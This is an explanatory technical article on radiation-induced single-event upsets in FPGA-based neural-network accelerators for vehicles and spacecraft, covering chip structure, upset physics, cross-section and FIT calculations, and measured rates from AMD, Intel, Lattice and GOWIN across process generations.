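# Single-event upsets in FPGA-based AI accelerators for vehicles and aerospace

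## FPGAs, neural-network accelerators and single-event upsets

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user defines after manufacture, unlike a processor, which runs programs on fixed circuitry. An FPGA contains many small logic elements, memories and wires, and stored bits set what each element does and how the wires connect them. Changing these bits changes the circuit. Some cars, satellites and experimental aircraft systems use FPGAs to run neural networks, which recognise clouds, pedestrians or runways by combining an image's pixels with thousands or millions of learned numbers called weights.

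A single-event upset (SEU) occurs when a single particle of radiation changes a stored bit. It does no lasting damage to the memory cell, which works normally once new data overwrites the wrong value. Binder, Smith and Holman published the first paper on the effect in 1975 to explain anomalies in satellites. In 1979, Ziegler and Lanford described how cosmic rays could also upset electronics at sea level.

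The effect of an upset in an FPGA depends on what the flipped bit stores. A flipped data bit gives a wrong number, as it would in any computer. But most large FPGAs also store their circuit definition in static random-access memory (SRAM), so a particle can alter the circuit itself. The fault then persists across calculations until something reloads the correct circuit definition.

### The parts of an FPGA

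The basic logic element is the look-up table (LUT), a small table of stored bits that implements one logic function. A LUT with six inputs holds 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs. If only the last bit is a 1, the LUT acts as an AND gate, and other contents give any other function of six inputs. Flip-flops next to the LUTs each store one bit, taking a new value on a clock edge and holding it until the next. According to the chipmaker AMD's *CLB Overview*, a "slice" in its UltraScale family contains eight six-input LUTs, sixteen storage elements, carry logic for additions, and multiplexers, which select one of several signals.

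Programmable switches connect the wires that run between the slices. AMD's *CLB Overview* (2025) describes a switch matrix that connects each logic block in the older 7 Series to the general routing. Multiplication would use many LUTs, so manufacturers add digital signal processing (DSP) blocks, which contain a ready-made multiplier and adder.

Block RAM consists of larger memory arrays spread through the chip. In an accelerator, it holds weights, instructions and activations (the values that one layer of a network passes to the next). AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Data Sheet* (2022) lists up to 35 megabits of block RAM and up to 36 megabits of a denser type called UltraRAM for this chip family, which combines FPGA fabric and Arm processors on one chip. Both types of memory have error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit in a word. Thirty-five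 megabits can hold a little over four million eight-bit weights. Larger networks have to keep most of their weights in external memory and fetch them from there.

The configuration memory controls all of these parts by holding the LUT contents, the switch settings and the operating modes of the memories, arithmetic blocks and pins. It makes up the vast majority of an SRAM-based FPGA's stored state, according to the survey *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026). Some other FPGAs store their configuration in flash cells, which are largely immune to upsets.

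### Mapping a neural network onto the chip

Most of the work in a neural network is one small operation, the multiply-accumulate. To compute one output of a layer, the hardware multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x values are activations, the w values are weights, and b is a constant learned in training. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs needs 100,000 multiply-accumulates, usually counted as 200,000 operations because each combines a multiplication and an addition. Trained networks commonly have 32-bit floating-point weights. Designers often convert these to integers of eight bits or fewer, a step called quantisation, because such integers need less memory and smaller multipliers.

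Some designers build a general engine once and give it a different stream of instructions for each network. AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU) works this way. A scheduler on the chip fetches instructions, an array of multipliers, adders and accumulators computes the layers in turn, and on-chip buffers hold intermediate data to reduce accesses to external memory. Xilinx, which AMD later bought, described this structure in an early guide. AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* (2023) lists eight sizes of engine, from B512 to B4096. They differ in how many pixels, input channels and output channels they process in parallel during convolution, the sliding-window sum that accounts for most of the computation in image networks.

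The other approach is to build a pipeline for one network, with separate hardware for every layer. The open-source tool FINN generates such pipelines. *On-orbit data processing utilizing FPGA-accelerated deep learning models* (Novoselnik, Mamić and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified version. The software trains the network with quantised numbers, converts it into a streaming data flow, creates one hardware block per layer and joins the blocks into a single core. Scripts then connect the core to memory and a processor and produce the configuration file. On a development board, an eight-bit network for finding water in satellite images used 112,157 LUTs, 63,162 flip-flops and 103 DSP blocks, but only 20 full-size block RAMs and two half-size ones.

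Antunes and Podobas judge that a pipeline may use the chip's resources more efficiently, while a shared engine may support larger networks. Many designs mix the two, for instance by reusing a few multipliers within each layer of a pipeline.

In a single multiply-accumulate on either kind of accelerator, a weight of 3 and an activation of 5 might be stored in block RAM as eight-bit words. Address counters, built from LUTs and flip-flops, select the two words. The routing carries their sixteen bits to a DSP block, where flip-flops capture them on a clock edge. The multiplier produces 15, the adder adds it to the running total, and more flip-flops hold the new total for the next cycle. After the last product, further logic scales the total back to eight bits, replaces a negative value with zero if the network uses that common rule, and passes the result to the next layer as an activation.

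The extent and duration of an upset's effects depend on which of these points it hits. If the bit worth 64 flips in the stored weight, 3 becomes 67 and the product becomes 335. The error recurs each time the circuit uses that weight, until the weight is reloaded. A flip in the running total spoils only that sum. If a flip in the configuration memory disconnects a wire that carries one bit of the activation, every product from that multiplier may be wrong until the configuration is rewritten. On a DPU, the multiplier serves many layers, so errors can arise throughout the network, whereas in a FINN pipeline they originate in one layer and recur there on every image.

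### Why vehicles and spacecraft use FPGAs

The alternatives to FPGAs all have drawbacks on a vehicle or satellite. General-purpose processors are flexible but slow at neural-network arithmetic. Graphics processors are fast, but they draw more power, and the heat is hard to remove in space. A custom chip, or ASIC, is the most efficient option, but it is expensive to develop, uneconomic in small numbers and impossible to change after launch. Antunes and Podobas see the FPGA as a compromise between customisation and cost.

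*Evaluating Four FPGA-accelerated Space Use Cases based on Neural Network Algorithms* (2026) reports FPGA speeds up to 34 times those of a CPU, and inference on as little as 1.5 watts. These gains can come with lower accuracy. Antunes and Podobas review a cloud detector by Reiter and colleagues that used one-bit weights to fit on a small FPGA. It processed 358 images per second on 2.4 watts, but its accuracy was 64%, against about 92% for the unquantised network on a CPU or graphics processor.

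On the road, the best-documented case is Subaru's EyeSight, a driver-assistance system that uses two forward cameras for functions such as pre-collision braking and lane keeping. Subaru switched from ASICs to a Zynq UltraScale+ chip to make the system more adaptable and its firmware easier to upgrade, according to AMD's *Company to Integrate Stereo Camera and AI Inference in Next-Generation EyeSight*. Subaru (2024) plans to base the next generation, due in the second half of the 2020s, on AMD's Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2. In October 2026, Subaru said that it and AMD had developed the core chip of a new integrated control unit, according to *斯巴鲁公布软件定义汽车计划* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

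In Versal Gen 2 chips, the neural network runs on an array of vector processors and the FPGA fabric handles the preprocessing, according to All About Industries. Upset rates measured on a network built in FPGA fabric therefore do not carry over directly to these chips. Mystkowska (2025), in *FPGA Prototype of CGR-AI Engine*, credits Versal with up to 430 trillion operations per second but counts its 35-watt power draw and its low predictability in time-critical tasks as weaknesses.

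The Polish company KP Labs has run neural networks in orbit on its Intuition-1 satellite since the launch in November 2023. According to KP Labs' *Intuition-1* (2024), the onboard computer, Leopard, uses FPGA-accelerated networks for tasks such as cloud masking, so that the satellite doesn't use its limited bandwidth on useless images. (KP Labs calls Leopard a Data Processing Unit, or DPU, which is different from AMD's DPU.) KP Labs' *Missions* lists the project as running from 2023 to 2027. A second Leopard unit went to the International Space Station in April 2025 and was still running that November, according to KP Labs' *LeopardISS* (2025). Science in Poland's *Polish-built LeopardISS computer successfully tested on International Space Station* reports that this unit did 3D mapping and ran AI models that assess soil from satellite images, and that its operators can load new algorithms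 from the ground. AMD describes a similar use of its Versal chips by the American satellite company NOVI.

Aircraft are at an earlier stage. The Swiss company Daedalean has worked on a reference design for neural-network avionics that pairs an Intel processor with an Intel Agilex FPGA. Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics* presents the design as a basis for future certifiable systems. Daedalean has also flown its vision software on a helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation. In *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), its chief executive discussed the flight and said the company hoped for its first certification by the end of 2025. Neither article describes an FPGA-based network in regular airline service.

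### Particles on the ground, in the air and in orbit

Cosmic rays, mostly protons, strike nitrogen and oxygen atoms high in the atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. Near the ground, neutrons are the main concern. A neutron has no charge and usually passes straight through a chip. Occasionally a fast one, with an energy of roughly 10 million electronvolts or more, hits an atomic nucleus in the silicon, and the charged fragments leave a trail of free charge. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips. The minimum amount needed is called the cell's critical charge.

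Thermal neutrons are neutrons that have slowed to an energy of about 0.025 electronvolts by colliding with surrounding material. They have too little energy to break up a silicon nucleus, but they can cause upsets in the some chips that contain boron-10. A boron-10 nucleus that absorbs a thermal neutron splits into an alpha particle and a lithium nucleus, either of which can upset a nearby cell. Water, concrete and fuel slow neutrons down, so the thermal flux depends heavily on what surrounds the chip. Alpha particles also come from traces of radioactive elements in the chip's packaging, at a rate that does not depend on altitude.

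On a high-latitude route at 40,000 feet, airliners are exposed to about 500 times the flux of these same neutrons at sea level in New York. The mix of particles in orbit is different and includes protons from the Sun, protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field in the Van Allen belts, and heavy ions from galactic cosmic rays. These ions are the bare nuclei of elements such as iron, and they leave a dense trail of charge without first having to hit a nucleus. The most energetic particles pass through any practical thickness of shielding.

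### Other radiation effects

Besides upsets, radiation can cause single-event transients, which are brief voltage pulses in the logic or on a wire. A transient fades harmlessly unless a storage element captures it, and its effect depends greatly on where it occurs. In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) tested a Zynq UltraScale+ chip, the XCZU9EG, in a neutron beam. They traced the corruption of 256 stored bits to one pulse on the clock signal of a single slice.

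A single-event functional interrupt (SEFI) is a loss of function that requires a reset, a reload or a similar recovery. The same team saw one in a block RAM of 1,024 words. Every even-numbered address took on the value of word 1022, and every odd-numbered address took on the value of word 1023. The team sensibly left these changes out of its upset count, because one fault in the memory's control circuitry would otherwise have been counted as thousands of separate flips. KP Labs credits error correction with preventing functional interrupts throughout Intuition-1's first year, though this is a manufacturer's own account and includes no event counts.

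Latch-up is more dangerous because it can burn out the chip. A particle switches on an unintended current path between power and ground, which stays on until someone cuts the power. Agiakatsikas and colleagues recorded two high-current events and cleared both by switching the board off and on. They had time to react because the current in the chip they tested climbs over minutes.

Total ionising dose is the gradual wear that radiation causes over months or years. It seriously limits missions in orbit, but Antunes and Podobas note that it depends mainly on the semiconductor technology. The circuit that a designer loads into the FPGA hardly affects it.

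### Cross-sections and failure rates

Two quantities describe exposure. Flux is the number of particles that cross a unit area in a given time, and fluence is the total number that have crossed it. The sensitivity of a device is its cross-section:

cross-section = number of events ÷ fluence

A cross-section is an area, in cm², and a larger one means more upsets at the same fluence. Researchers report cross-sections per bit, per device or per system, and confusing these produces errors of many orders of magnitude. Agiakatsikas and colleagues counted 2,417 configuration upsets in the XCZU9EG at a fluence of 1.2 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm². That gives 2.01 × 10⁻⁸ cm² for the device and, by their calculation, 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit, which implies about 109 million configuration bits.

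A measured cross-section also depends on which events are counted. Static cross-sections are based on changes in memory, while dynamic cross-sections are based on wrong outputs from a running application. The dynamic cross-section is often much smaller because many upsets occur in bits that the application never uses.

To turn a cross-section into a rate, engineers multiply it by the flux at the place of use. The usual unit is FIT, the number of failures in one billion device-hours, although many authors also use it for upsets. At sea level in New York the flux is about 13 neutrons per cm² per hour. A device with a cross-section of 1 × 10⁻⁹ cm² therefore has a rate of:

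10⁻⁹ cm² × 13 per cm² per hour × 10⁹ hours = 13 FIT

The mean time to failure, in hours, is one billion divided by the FIT rate. Here that is about 77 million hours, or nearly 8,800 years. Rates add up across a fleet of cars, so a million of these devices running at once would average one event every 77 hours.

The configuration memory, block RAM and shift-register memory of the XCZU9EG have a combined static cross-section of about 1.17 × 10⁻⁷ cm². At sea level, this corresponds to roughly 1,500 FIT, or one upset every 75 years, and not all of those upsets would affect the output.

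The flux and the cross-section must refer to the same particles. The figure of 13 neutrons covers only fast ones, so the result leaves out thermal neutrons and alpha particles. Putting a higher flux into the formula does not give an orbital rate, because heavy ions have a different cross-section from neutrons.

### Beam tests and fault injection

At one upset in 75 years, nobody can measure a rate by watching a single chip on a bench. Laboratories speed up the process with particle beams. At ChipIr, the facility in Oxfordshire that Agiakatsikas and colleagues used, protons hit a tungsten target and release neutrons with a range of energies close to that in the atmosphere. The chip received 5.6 million neutrons per cm² every second. Six hours of this matched about 9.2 billion hours in New York, or roughly a million years. (The paper gives 1.3 million hours, which does not fit its own fluence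 and flux.)

A beam test irradiates everything in its path, including control registers and power circuits where engineers cannot deliberately inject faults, and it measures an error rate. It provides much less information about causes, because when an accelerator misclassifies an image during the test, the experimenters often cannot tell which flipped bit was responsible.

The high upset rate in the test can also distort the results. In the XCZU9EG experiment, a configuration upset occurred about every nine seconds, but the team reloaded the chip only about every 23 minutes. That is fine for counting flipped bits, but in a test of a working accelerator, dozens of faults would accumulate and act together, which would hardly ever happen on the road.

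Another weakness is that some results rest on very few errors. With 2,417 upsets, the statistical uncertainty is about 2%. In the same campaign, a program that computes cryptographic hashes produced only two wrong outputs in 67,787 runs, so the true error rate could be several times higher or lower. An earlier team from Brigham Young University saw no errors in its processor tests and calculated its cross-sections as if it had seen one. Results based on many upsets also differ between campaigns. Published neutron cross-sections for the XCZU9EG's configuration memory range from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit.

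In fault injection, engineers flip a chosen bit, in the real hardware or in a simulation, then run the network and compare its output with the correct one. They can repeat this for thousands of bits to learn which ones affect the output. The method doesn't show how often a particle would flip those bits, and engineers can only inject faults into parts of the chip that their tools can reach.

The two methods are therefore most useful in combination. For each kind of memory, the expected failure rate is:

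FIT = number of bits × cross-section per bit × share of upsets that cause a failure × flux × 10⁹

Designers can estimate an accelerator's failure rate by multiplying its upset rate, calculated from the cross-section measured in a beam test, by the share of upsets that fault injection shows to be harmful. For example, 100 million configuration bits with the XCZU9EG's measured sensitivity would have about 240 FIT of upsets in New York. If 1% of those upsets were harmful, the failure rate would be about 2.4 FIT. This estimate assumes that upsets arrive one at a time, and it misses faults in circuitry that injection cannot reach, so a beam test of the finished accelerator remains a valuable check. Few designers carry one out. Among the Earth-observation accelerators that Antunes and Podobas reviewed, only those of Sabogal and colleagues combined built-in fault tolerance with a beam test.

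## How a particle flips a bit, and whether smaller transistors raise the risk

Most of the memory in an SRAM-based FPGA, including configuration bits and block RAM, uses variants of the six-transistor SRAM cell. A particle flips the cell by delivering charge to one side of it faster than the cell can remove it. Measurements mostly show that individual bits have become less vulnerable as transistors have shrunk, although engineers long expected the opposite because smaller transistors hold less charge. Whether a whole chip becomes more vulnerable depends on how much memory it has and of which kind.

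### A strike on a six-transistor cell

An inverter is a pair of transistors whose output is the opposite of its input. An SRAM cell joins two inverters in a loop, so each one's output holds the other's input in place. Two more transistors connect the cell to the wires used to read and write it. The cell stores a 1 by keeping its left side at the supply voltage and its right side at zero, and stores a 0 by doing the reverse.

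In each inverter, one transistor conducts and the other is off. When the left side is high, a conducting transistor connects it to the supply, and an off transistor separates it from ground. The off transistor's drain, the terminal attached to the left side, is a weak point. The full supply voltage lies across the junction between this drain and the silicon beneath it, and the electric field there pulls in nearby loose electrons. The off transistor on the low side is also a weak point, but it is pMOS rather than nMOS and collects charge less efficiently, according to *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024).

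A charged particle that crosses the silicon knocks electrons loose along its path, leaving positively charged gaps called holes. If the path runs through or near the weak drain, the field sweeps electrons into the left side of the cell within picoseconds. Others arrive more slowly from deeper in the silicon. Their negative charge lowers the voltage there, while the conducting transistor feeds in current from the supply and pushes the voltage back up.

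If the supply current restores the left side's voltage soon enough, the cell keeps its bit. If the left side stays low for too long, the other inverter responds and the right side starts to rise. This switches off the transistor that was restoring the left side and switches on the one that pulls it to ground. The loop then completes the change, and the cell settles with its two sides swapped, undamaged but holding the wrong bit.

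### Critical charge

A simple calculation gives the scale of a cell's critical charge, the least that will flip it. Suppose one side of the cell has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (fF) and the supply is 0.8 volts:

stored charge = 1 fF × 0.8 V = 0.8 femtocoulombs (fC)

That is about 5,000 electrons. The critical charge differs somewhat from the stored charge. A flip requires the voltage to fall only as far as the other inverter's switching point, which lowers the figure, but the supply keeps adding current during the strike, which raises it. Chatterjee (2020), in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, cites simulations that put the critical charge of a flip-flop at 1.8 fC in a 28 nm process and 0.9 fC in a 16 nm process. (Such names label generations of manufacturing and no longer match any one dimension of the transistor.)

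Creating an electron-hole pair in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a particle that deposits 1 million electronvolts (1 MeV) frees about 278,000 pairs, or 44 fC. This is 55 times the charge in the example cell. Most of that charge never reaches the cell, because the particle spreads it along a path of several micrometres and the drain is much smaller.

The place and direction of the strike also matter. *FinFET and Nanowire SRAM Radiation Hardness Studies using Ab initio-TCAD Simulation Framework* (2022) compares simulated strikes at different points. In a single transistor, a strike at one point produced only 37% as much charge as the worst strike, but in a complete SRAM cell, flipping the cell took similar particles at both points. A cell's critical charge is therefore a useful summary, but not a fixed threshold for every strike.

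### The argument that shrinking raises the risk

In 2001, Hareland, Maiz and colleagues at Intel linked lower voltages and smaller stored charges to steadily rising estimates of error rates in logic chips. The Chinese FPGA maker GOWIN still makes this argument in its 2025 white paper *Mitigating Single-Event Upsets (SEUs) in FPGAs*, which presents SRAM cells as more susceptible as their transistors get smaller. The full argument is that smaller cells hold less charge, so weaker particles can flip them; more cells fit on each chip; and the cells lie closer together, so one particle can flip several. All of this is true, but other things also change as transistors shrink.

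There is good evidence that low-energy particles now contribute to upsets. Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues (2021), in *0.1–10 MeV Neutron Soft Error Rate in Accelerator and Atmospheric Environments*, found that neutrons below 10 MeV can contribute significantly to upsets in SRAMs made with small transistors. The usual figure for neutron flux in New York excludes these neutrons. Muons, which make up most of the secondary cosmic-ray particles at ground level, are another possible source of upsets. Hashimoto (2022), in *Muon-induced Soft Errors in FinFET and Planar SRAMs*, calculates that a slow muon can leave 1.8 fC of charge in a sensitive layer half a micrometre deep, which would exceed the critical charge of many modern cells. Fast muons leave about a hundredth of that or less. In SRAMs down to 16 nm, muons have so far added very little to the upsets from neutrons and alpha particles.

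The main objection is that a smaller cell is also a smaller target. Engineers often describe the balance with an approximate formula:

upset rate per bit ∝ flux × A × exp(−Q_crit ÷ Q_coll)

A is the sensitive area of the drain, Q_crit is the critical charge, and Q_coll reflects how much charge a strike typically delivers to the cell. Suppose a new process halves every length and also halves the critical charge. The area falls to a quarter. The effect of the lower critical charge depends on the starting point:

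| Before shrinking | If Q_coll stays the same | If Q_coll also halves |
|---|---|---|
| Q_crit equal to Q_coll | Rate per bit falls by 59% | Rate per bit falls by 75% |
| Q_crit four times Q_coll | Rate per bit rises by 85% | Rate per bit falls by 75% |

If a cell was already easy to flip, most strikes on its drain caused an upset before the change, so lowering the critical charge adds few upsets and the smaller target matters more. Lowering it adds proportionally more upsets in a cell that was harder to flip. If Q_coll is unchanged, the two effects cancel when the critical charge is about 2.8 times Q_coll.

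Q_coll has fallen, largely because transistors have changed shape. A conventional planar transistor lies flat in the silicon, and its drain collects charge from well below the surface. In a FinFET, the current flows through a thin upright fin that only a narrow neck connects to the silicon underneath. A particle that frees 12.5 fC per micrometre would leave about 0.6 fC in a fin 50 nanometres tall, but 12.5 fC in a micrometre of silicon below a planar drain.

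According to *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022), FinFET and planar SRAM cells of the same generation have the same critical charge, but the FinFET cells collect less charge. Simulations predicted a 15-fold drop in upsets, but proton tests of 22 nm FinFETs against 32 nm planar transistors showed a drop by a factor of 1.5 to 4. The next design, in which the gate surrounds the channel, may reduce collection further. In *Prediction of Alpha-Particle-Immune Gate-All-Around Field-Effect Transistors*, Lu, Wong and Arghavani simulated a cell that no single alpha particle could flip.

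Cell design also affects the upset rate, and a cell with a higher critical charge can still have more upsets. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* compares a conventional cell with one that uses the smallest transistors the process allows. The conventional cell had a 30% higher critical charge because its wider transistors have more capacitance. It still had a 40% higher error rate in alpha-particle tests, because wider transistors also have larger drains.

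Having more cells per chip can offset a lower upset rate per bit. If halving every length puts four times as many cells in the same area, a 75% fall in the rate per bit leaves the rate per chip unchanged. Chatterjee reaches a similar conclusion from measurements, mostly with alpha particles, from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Upsets per bit fell with each generation, but upsets per chip stayed almost constant for a given area of silicon. He expects the rate for complete systems to rise, because they contain more chips.

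### AMD's measurements from 90 nm to 7 nm

AMD publishes upset rates for eight generations of its FPGAs, including those sold under the Xilinx name. It measures cross-sections in a neutron beam at Los Alamos. It also runs chips under natural radiation at various locations and altitudes and corrects the results to sea level in New York. The table shows one high-end or general family from most generations.

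| Process and family | Configuration cross-section (cm² per bit) | Block RAM cross-section (cm² per bit) | Configuration rate (FIT per megabit) | Block RAM rate (FIT per megabit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, Virtex-4 | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.74 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 263 | 484 |
| 65 nm, Virtex-5 | 6.70 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.96 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 165 | 692 |
| 40 nm, Virtex-6 | 1.26 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 105 | 213 |
| 28 nm, Kintex 7 and Virtex 7 | 5.69 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 40 | 42 |
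| 20 nm, UltraScale | 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.43 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 32 | 58 |
| 16 nm, UltraScale+ | 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.82 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 | 15 |
| 7 nm, Versal | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.7 | 15 |

A configuration bit at 7 nm has about one six-hundredth of the neutron cross-section of a bit at 90 nm, which contradicts the claim that smaller transistors are more vulnerable. However, the cross-section nearly doubled between 65 nm and 40 nm, well outside the stated uncertainty of 18%. The same two families show a decrease under natural radiation, which suggests that the beam figures are not fully reliable on their own.

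The configuration cross-section fell almost tenfold between 20 nm and 16 nm, when AMD moved to FinFETs. The cells shrank only slightly, so most of the drop must have come from the new transistor structure or from changes in cell design.

Block RAM also improved until 16 nm, but not at 7 nm. Its cross-section is nominally 22% higher at 7 nm than at 16 nm, though the error ranges overlap, and the rate under natural radiation is 15 FIT per megabit in both generations. A block-RAM bit on a Versal chip is now about 46 times as sensitive to neutrons as a configuration bit. AMD doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that block RAM has to be both dense and fast, while configuration cells rarely change, so designers can make them slower and more robust.

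UltraRAM did improve, from 10.2 FIT per megabit at 16 nm to 2.0 at 7 nm. If an accelerator stores 32 megabits of weights in block RAM, their upset rate would stay at about 480 FIT after a move from 16 nm to 7 nm. Storing the same weights in Versal's UltraRAM would reduce the rate to about 64 FIT. Both figures are before any error correction.

Upset rates can differ widely between chips with transistors of similar size. AMD's Artix 7 and Kintex 7 families are both made at 28 nm, but thermal neutrons cause 29 FIT per megabit of configuration upsets in Artix 7 and 1.1 in Kintex 7. Thermal neutrons act mainly through boron-10, so the two families' versions of the 28 nm process probably leave different amounts of boron near the cells.

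Tests of other circuits beyond 7 nm also show an uneven trend. Xiong, Feeley and colleagues, in *Soft Error Characterization of D-FFs at the 5-nm Bulk FinFET Technology*, found that 5 nm flip-flops had about twice the overall error rate of 7 nm ones, because critical charge had fallen by more than collected charge. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER*, found that SRAM also got worse between 7 nm and 5 nm but improved again at 3 nm. The 3 nm cells were unusually sensitive to supply voltage, and their upset rate changed exponentially with it, so a designer who lowers the voltage to save power could lose much of that improvement. Simulations in *Evaluation of Fin Geometry and VT-Variant on Single-Event Effects* also found that circuit-level choices had a strong effect on collected charge, while changes in fin geometry from 7 nm to 3 nm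 had little.

### Upsets per chip

Growing capacity could cancel the gain in rates per megabit. The 16 nm XCZU9EG has 274,080 LUTs and a configuration file of 212 million bits, of which about 34 million are block-RAM contents. The 7 nm Versal VC1902 has 899,840 LUTs, 34 megabits of block RAM and 130 megabits of UltraRAM, according to AMD. AMD's *PDI Size Estimation* (2026) gives a maximum of 714.9 megabits for the VC1902's programmable logic, including initial memory contents. Subtracting the memories leaves at most about 178 megabits of configuration data for the XCZU9EG and 551 megabits for the VC1902.

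| | XCZU9EG (16 nm) | VC1902 (7 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration memory | 890 FIT | 390 FIT |
| Block RAM | 500 FIT | 510 FIT |
| UltraRAM | none | 260 FIT |
| Total | about 1,390 FIT | about 1,160 FIT |

These figures estimate upsets in New York, not failures. They are the bit counts multiplied by AMD's rates under natural radiation. AMD gives a 50% error for its 7 nm rates for configuration memory and block RAM, so the totals are too uncertain to rank the two chips, but they do support Chatterjee's view that the rate per chip stays roughly constant. The newer chip has more than three times as many LUTs, so it has far fewer upsets per unit of logic. Configuration memory accounts for almost two-thirds of the upsets on the older chip and about one-third on the newer one.

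A very large chip can have enough bits to cancel out a lower upset rate per bit. The biggest Versal device, the VP1902, has up to 4,582 megabits of configuration data, which would mean about 3,200 FIT, or one upset every 36 years. AMD describes it as an emulation-class chip with more than 18.5 million logic cells. Such chips are used to imitate other chips before manufacture, so a car or satellite is unlikely to carry one. For a given neural network, the number of bits it uses matters more than the size of the largest chip on sale. A network that moves to a newer FPGA without using more bits keeps the full benefit of the lower rate per bit.

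### Other manufacturers

AMD's figures cover only its own cell designs, so the trend might not hold elsewhere. Keller and Wirthlin (2019), in *Single-Event Characterization of a Stratix 10 FPGA Using Neutron Irradiation*, tested an Intel chip made in a 14 nm FinFET process. They recorded 28,681 configuration upsets and calculated a cross-section of 2.45 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit, which is one-twentieth of the figure for Intel's 28 nm Stratix V and within 10% of AMD's result at 16 nm. The cross-section per bit therefore fell by a similar amount for two manufacturers with different factories when they moved from planar transistors to FinFETs.

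The next table compares several makers on the same scale. It includes only upsets from fast neutrons, and AMD's beam cross-sections are converted to upset rates using a flux of 13 neutrons per cm² per hour.

| Maker and process | Configuration memory (FIT per megabit) | Block RAM (FIT per megabit) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, 28 nm planar (Kintex 7) | 74 | 72 |
| Lattice, 28 nm FD-SOI | 2.7–3.4 | 6.9 |
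| GOWIN, 22 nm | 59 | 165 |
| AMD, 16 nm FinFET | 3.5 | 13 |
| Intel, 14 nm FinFET | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| AMD, 7 nm FinFET | 0.3 | 16 |

The Lattice figures come from Lattice Semiconductor's *Single Event Upset (SEU) Report for Nexus Platform* (2023). FD-SOI, or fully depleted silicon on insulator, places the transistors in a very thin film of silicon above an insulating layer. The insulator blocks charge from the silicon below, so the drain can collect only what a particle frees in the film. With this structure, the upset rate of Lattice's 28 nm configuration memory matches that of AMD's 16 nm memory and is less than one-twentieth that of AMD's planar chips from the same generation. The table gives a range for Lattice because users can choose a faster operating mode, which makes the cells slightly easier to flip.

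GOWIN's data undermine the general claim in its own white paper. The company designed a special configuration cell for its 22 nm chips and measured 59 FIT per megabit, compared with 165 for the standard cell in its 55 nm chips. The 22 nm block RAM, which uses the foundry's standard cell, also measured 165. Block RAM and configuration memory are different types of memory, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the lower rate came from the cell design and that shrinking a standard cell had little effect.

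### Heavy ions

Neutron results may not apply in orbit, where heavy ions deposit much more charge. An ion's linear energy transfer (LET) is the energy it loses per unit of path, expressed in MeV·cm²/mg. In silicon, an LET of 1 MeV·cm²/mg frees roughly 10 fC of charge per micrometre. An argon ion with an LET of 8.8 frees about 90 fC per micrometre, enough to flip nearly any ordinary SRAM cell if it hits the cell's sensitive area. At such levels, the chance of an upset depends more on the size of that area than on the critical charge.

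Mayo, Durán and colleagues, in *Multiple Cell Upsets in the Configuration RAM of a 7-nm FinFET SoC*, irradiated a VC1902 with five kinds of ion and compared it with older Xilinx chips at an LET of 8.8. The cross-section per configuration bit was 2.12 × 10⁻⁹ cm² at 28 nm, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 20 nm and about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 16 nm. At 7 nm, they counted 874 single-bit upsets in 59.8 million bits at a fluence of 9 × 10⁵ ions per cm², which gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² per bit. This is about a sixfold fall from 16 nm, at least as large as each of the two earlier steps. It contradicts their judgement that the trend has slowed since 16 nm, which they base on the 7 nm result being not very different from the 16 nm one.

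The comparison is imperfect because different teams tested the chips and almost all the configuration bits in the Versal test held zeros. In the 16 nm family, Lee, King and colleagues (2018) found that configuration cells holding a 0 flipped 1.9 times as often as cells holding a 1. If Versal cells behave similarly, the Versal test overstates the rate for a normal design. Lee and colleagues also found that, at high LET, the fitted cross-section for a block-RAM bit was 30 times that of a configuration bit, although the upper end of the configuration curve is based on few upsets.

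### The XCZU9EG in a neutron beam

Several independent tests of the 16 nm XCZU9EG make it possible to check the manufacturer's numbers. For their static test at ChipIr, Agiakatsikas and colleagues loaded a design that used every slice, block RAM and DSP block on the chip. They turned off the block-RAM clocks so that voltage pulses on the clock wires would not add false upsets. Every 28 seconds, a computer read out the chip's entire memory and compared it with the original contents.

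| Memory | Upsets | Cross-section of the device (cm²) | Published cross-section per bit (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration memory | 2,417 | 2.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Block RAM | 10,118 | 8.42 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Shift registers made from LUTs | 1,462 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.32 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Each type of memory received the same fluence, and block RAM produced 72% of the upsets despite having far fewer bits than the configuration memory. The published cross-section per bit probably understates block RAM's sensitivity. Dividing the device cross-section by the published value implies about 70 million bits of block RAM, but the chip has only 33.6 million. With the correct bit count, the cross-section is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit.

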